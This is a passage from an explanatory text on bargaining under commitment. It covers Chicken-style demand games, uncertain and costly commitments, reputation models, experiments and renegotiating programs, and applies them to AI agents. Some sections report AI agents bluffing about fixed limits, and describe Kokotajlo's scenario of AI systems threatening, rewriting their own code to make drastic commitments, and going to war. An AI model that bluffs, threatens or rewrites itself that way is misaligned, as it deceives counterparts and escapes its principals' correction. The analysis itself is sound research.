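
A buyer's limit of 65 can rule out any deal if the seller has bound its agent too.

### Two firm demands

In the sale between 60 and 100, suppose each side can either stay flexible or commit to taking 30 of the surplus of 40. A committed buyer pays at most 70, and a committed seller accepts at least 90. Each side decides before it learns what the other has done. If both stay flexible, they agree on a price of 80. The table shows the gains, with the buyer's first.

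| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Buyer commits | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It has two stable outcomes in which one side commits and the other gives way, but nothing in the payoffs determines which side that should be. If both sides reason alike, they have to randomise. Let p be the probability that the other side commits. The average gains are

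- 30(1 − p) from committing, and
- 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p from staying flexible.

These are equal at p = 1/2, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side commits half the time. A quarter of negotiations then fail, and each side expects 15. Each would expect 20 if neither could commit.

Larger demands cause more negotiations to fail and leave each side with less on average. If the only available commitment is to take 35, each side commits three quarters of the time, 56% of negotiations fail, and each side gets 8.75 on average. If the only available commitment is to take 25, 6% fail and each side averages 18.75.

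### Commitments that may not hold

Many commitments are less than certain. Suppose an attempt to commit to 30 holds with probability q, independently for each side, and otherwise leaves that side flexible. If the other side also makes an attempt, the average gains are

- 30q(1 − q) + 10q(1 − q) + 20(1 − q)² = 20(1 − q²) from trying, and
- 10q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 10q from staying flexible.

If the other side tries to commit, trying is better when q is below one half. If the other side stays flexible, trying brings 20 + 10q, which is more than the 20 from staying flexible too. So when q is below one half, each side does better to try whatever the other does, and they reach an impasse with probability q². At q = 0.4, 16% of negotiations fail and each side earns 16.8 on average. Both would be better off if neither tried, as with the two firms that both added a bonus.

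In the symmetric equilibrium, more reliable commitments don't help either side once their reliability, q, exceeds one half. Each side then tries to commit with probability 1/(2q), so the failure rate stays at a quarter and each side's expected payoff stays at 15.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, first turned Schelling's idea into a formal model of this problem. Both sides announce demands, and each then privately learns its penalty for backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a close variant in which the penalty is larger than the whole surplus with probability q and zero otherwise. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which talks fail with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

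Dutta summarises a harsher result from Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008). In their model, chance alone decides whether a commitment holds, and both sides demand the entire surplus. Suppose that in the sale, the only side whose commitment holds takes all 40. Trying to commit against a rival who also tries then brings 20(1 − q²) on average, while staying flexible brings 20(1 − q), so trying is better for every q between 0 and 1. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that such clashes may be unavoidable when the sides can commit only before the talks and can't be sure of succeeding.

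*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargaining in which commitments lapse at random times. Both sides start by committing to incompatible offers and reach a deal once one commitment lapses. If each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing on any day, the wait averages about five days. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster, which is a reason to give an agent's limits short expiry dates.

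The problem grows with the number of parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models three or more players who can each commit to rejecting any share below a threshold they choose. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. Equilibria without delay exist only if commitments are likely enough to hold and there are few enough players. But if a deal can go ahead when one player refuses, every equilibrium of the kind the paper studies is efficient, because a player that demands too much risks being left out. A firm that needs four suppliers should therefore negotiate with five if it can.

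### When backing down has a price

A side that has left a deposit can still back down by giving up the deposit. It is less likely to do so the more the other side demands, because it gains less by giving in. Suppose the buyer has committed to paying no more than 70, and backing down would cost it an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If the seller insists on a gain of 30, the buyer gains 10 by giving in, so it gives in only when backing down costs less than 10. That happens a quarter of the time, and the seller earns 7.5 on average. If the seller insists on only 20, the buyer gives in half the time and the seller earns 10 on average.

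Dutta shows that this effect can rule out impasse. The costs have to come from a continuous range, and both sides have to learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. Talks then never fail in equilibrium if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

Agreement is easier still when both sides know the costs from the start. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses a one-shot game in which a side pays a fixed amount for every unit it concedes from its original demand. Let this amount be k for the buyer and m for the seller. In any equilibrium without randomising, the sides agree at once, and the ratio of the seller's share to the buyer's lies between

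m/(1 + k) and (1 + m)/k.

| Buyer's cost per unit conceded | Seller's cost per unit conceded | Range of prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.3 to 86.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 78.9 to 81.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 92.7 to 96.4 |

High costs of backing down on both sides push the price towards 80, while a high cost on only one side benefits that side, as Schelling argued. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the game to many rounds. The sides still agree immediately if they never follow a plan that both would rather renegotiate. In other equilibria, agreement is delayed, and the sides make extreme demands that they soften over time.

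These results suggest that a principal does better with a visible deposit that shrinks with every unit the agent concedes than with an instruction that may or may not hold. With the deposit, the rival can work out which demands will make the agent give way.

### Imitating an inflexible bargainer

A flexible side can also pretend to be committed. In a model by Abreu and Gul (2000), which Dutta describes briefly, there is a small chance that a bargainer is truly inflexible. Flexible bargainers imitate the inflexible ones to get a larger share, which can delay agreement.

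For example, in a simplified version of the sale, suppose each side thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never accept less than 30, and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. A flexible side can give in and take 10, or wait in the hope of 30. It loses 0.1 by waiting a day but gains an extra 20 if the other side gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 0.5% chance of giving in each day.

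In equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly this rate. A deal takes about 100 days on average, and a flexible side expects to gain only 10, the same as if it had given in at once. Proposing 80 wouldn't help, because it would reveal that the side is flexible and give the other a reason to hold out. A 1% chance of meeting an inflexible bargainer therefore halves each side's expected gain compared with an even split.

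The buyer does much better with a more modest demand. Suppose it insists on 25 instead of 30, and the seller still sees a 1% chance that the buyer is inflexible. The seller now loses more by waiting, because it could have 15 immediately. To make the seller willing to wait, a buyer who is bluffing would have to give in more often, at 1% a day. Each day without a concession is therefore stronger evidence that the buyer is inflexible. The seller can't build a reputation as quickly, so in equilibrium it gives in at the start with a probability of about 78%. A flexible buyer then expects almost 22. Dutta's 2012 thesis mentions that in models of inflexible bargainers, a lower demand can make the opponent concede at the outset.

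A good alternative also weakens the bluff. A buyer that can gain 12 by shopping elsewhere will leave rather than accept 10, so a seller who pretends to be inflexible at 90 loses the sale. Dutta reports that Compte and Jehiel (2002) found that such alternatives may cancel out the effect of inflexible types.

One line in a prompt is enough for an AI agent to imitate commitment. The rival that Wang and colleagues trained by search claimed a fixed cap and then doubled it. But a rival that can test a copy of the agent or verify its code can find out whether the limit is real without waiting 100 days.

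### What people do with binding demands

Game theory predicts that bargainers will use commitments as aggressively as they can. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this with pairs of people dividing 12 euros. In each pair, a proposer offered a split and a responder set the lowest share they would accept. If the pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

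In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment that the proposer would see. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 they would get anyway. Responders instead asked for about half or a little more. In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. The proposer had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait and match their offer to the responder's commitment. But proposers also committed to half, and responders kept even closer to half.

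Two commitments to half are compatible, so they don't cause an impasse. In the later rounds, pairs that could commit lost almost none of the money, while pairs that couldn't still lost a significant amount through rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best.

A shared idea of fairness may prevent the clash one would expect from the payoffs alone. AI agents may not have one, especially if their developers select them for how much profit they make. In the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, agents could bind themselves only through contracts that both had accepted, so it didn't test one-sided demands. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, dominant agents got better terms but reached more impasses, as one would expect if firmness works like an unreliable commitment.

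### The race to commit first

As with smart contracts, each side would like to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could race to bind themselves before thinking it through. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever the victim might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

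The outcome of such a race depends on what each agent knows when it commits. An agent that learns of the other's commitment will adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Both may then commit to incompatible demands without knowing of each other's commitments.

Even agents that only want to resist unfair demands can clash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems have each committed to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

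The sale shows how these standards differ. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer has only 75 to spend. The seller can then gain at most 15, while the buyer could gain up to 40. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives a price of 75. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, here 73%, for a price of about 70.9. If the seller has committed to the Nash solution and the buyer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they reach no deal, even though each has committed only to what it considers fair.

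One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight costly battles. He answers that an AI system could make a drastic commitment by changing its own code, that others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some systems may be hard to retaliate against. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. The argument also depends on agents being able to bind themselves firmly, which an ordinary prompt doesn't allow.

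### Ways to slow the race

An agent that waits can learn what the other side values before it commits, but in the sale a side that waits alone may end up with 10. A marketplace could make both sides wait. It might, for example, make commitments binding only if their owners confirm them an hour later, in random order. If both sides have announced a demand for 30, the side drawn first confirms its demand and the other withdraws. Each side then expects 20 instead of 15, and no deals fail. The rule works only if neither side can bind itself outside the marketplace.

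Another idea is for an agent to avoid learning about the other side, so that the other side's commitments can't influence its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally recommended committing before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now makes the weaker claim that its solution can keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

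Conditional demands avoid some clashes. A side could insist on 30 against a flexible rival but accept an even split with a rival that has made the same conditional demand, so two such sides would get 20 each. But each must be able to read the other's commitment, and a rival that has committed unconditionally to 30 will still cause an impasse.

An agent can also avoid rewarding early commitment without refusing every deal. Suppose the buyer accepts a price of 90 with probability just below two thirds. The seller's average gain from demanding 90 is then just below 20, so the seller does better by asking for 80. If the seller demands 90 anyway, the buyer gains about 6.7 on average instead of the 10 it would get by always accepting. The rule therefore deters the seller only if the seller knows and believes it before committing.

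This rule loses fewer deals to honest disagreement than a flat refusal does. With the budget of 75, a buyer that thinks the seller deserves a gain of 10.9 would accept the seller's demand for 15 about 73% of the time, while a buyer that flatly refused would lose every deal.

### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that read each other's code can still make incompatible demands, since the folk theorem allows many outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

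| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each side expects the other's program to give in to an unconditional demand, each does best to submit a program that always insists on its own favourite slot. Neither program then gives in, and the meeting doesn't happen.

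DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to each program:

1. The program checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both sides and that it would accept instead.
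4. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, both programs play their defaults.

Naming a set of outcomes lets a program include its favourite and still accept a lesser one. The set also has to depend on the other program. If a program always included slot 3, the shared rule might pick slot 3 even when the other program would have accepted a slot that was better for the first.

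The fallback is the worst payoff each side could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that leaves no possible gain unused. In the meeting example this is 1 for each side, which they can reach through slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a side never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to this point. It can leave out any outcome that would give the other side more than the fallback at its own expense, so the other side gains no bargaining power. If both sides are willing, each gets at least its fallback payoff. The sides don't need correct beliefs about each other's programs, but the proof has several other assumptions:

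- Each program can read the other's source code exactly and recognise the renegotiation step.
- Neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback to its set.
- A side that is indifferent chooses to renegotiate and to accept more outcomes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because sides with conflicting interests may still fail to improve on the fallback.

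Suppose the sale can only happen at a price of 70, 80 or 90. The worst efficient outcome for either side gives it a gain of 10. If both sides have committed to a gain of 30, their programs could fall back on a coin toss between a sale at 80 and no sale, which gives each side 10 on average.

Each side may respond to this safety net by committing more often. Against a flexible rival, committing now earns 30 and staying flexible earns 20. Both choices earn 10 against a committed rival, so committing is never worse. If both sides always commit, each earns 10, which is less than the 15 they expected when a clash meant no deal. The theorem guarantees the 10 but includes no comparison with what the sides would have earned without renegotiation.

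If any price between 60 and 100 is possible, a side's worst efficient outcome gives it nothing, so the guarantee is no better than an impasse. Renegotiation is more useful when an impasse does active harm. If an impasse would lead to a lawsuit that costs each side 15, the fallback avoids that loss. Like a surrogate goal, it makes a failed negotiation less harmful, even if the sides never agree on how to share the gain.
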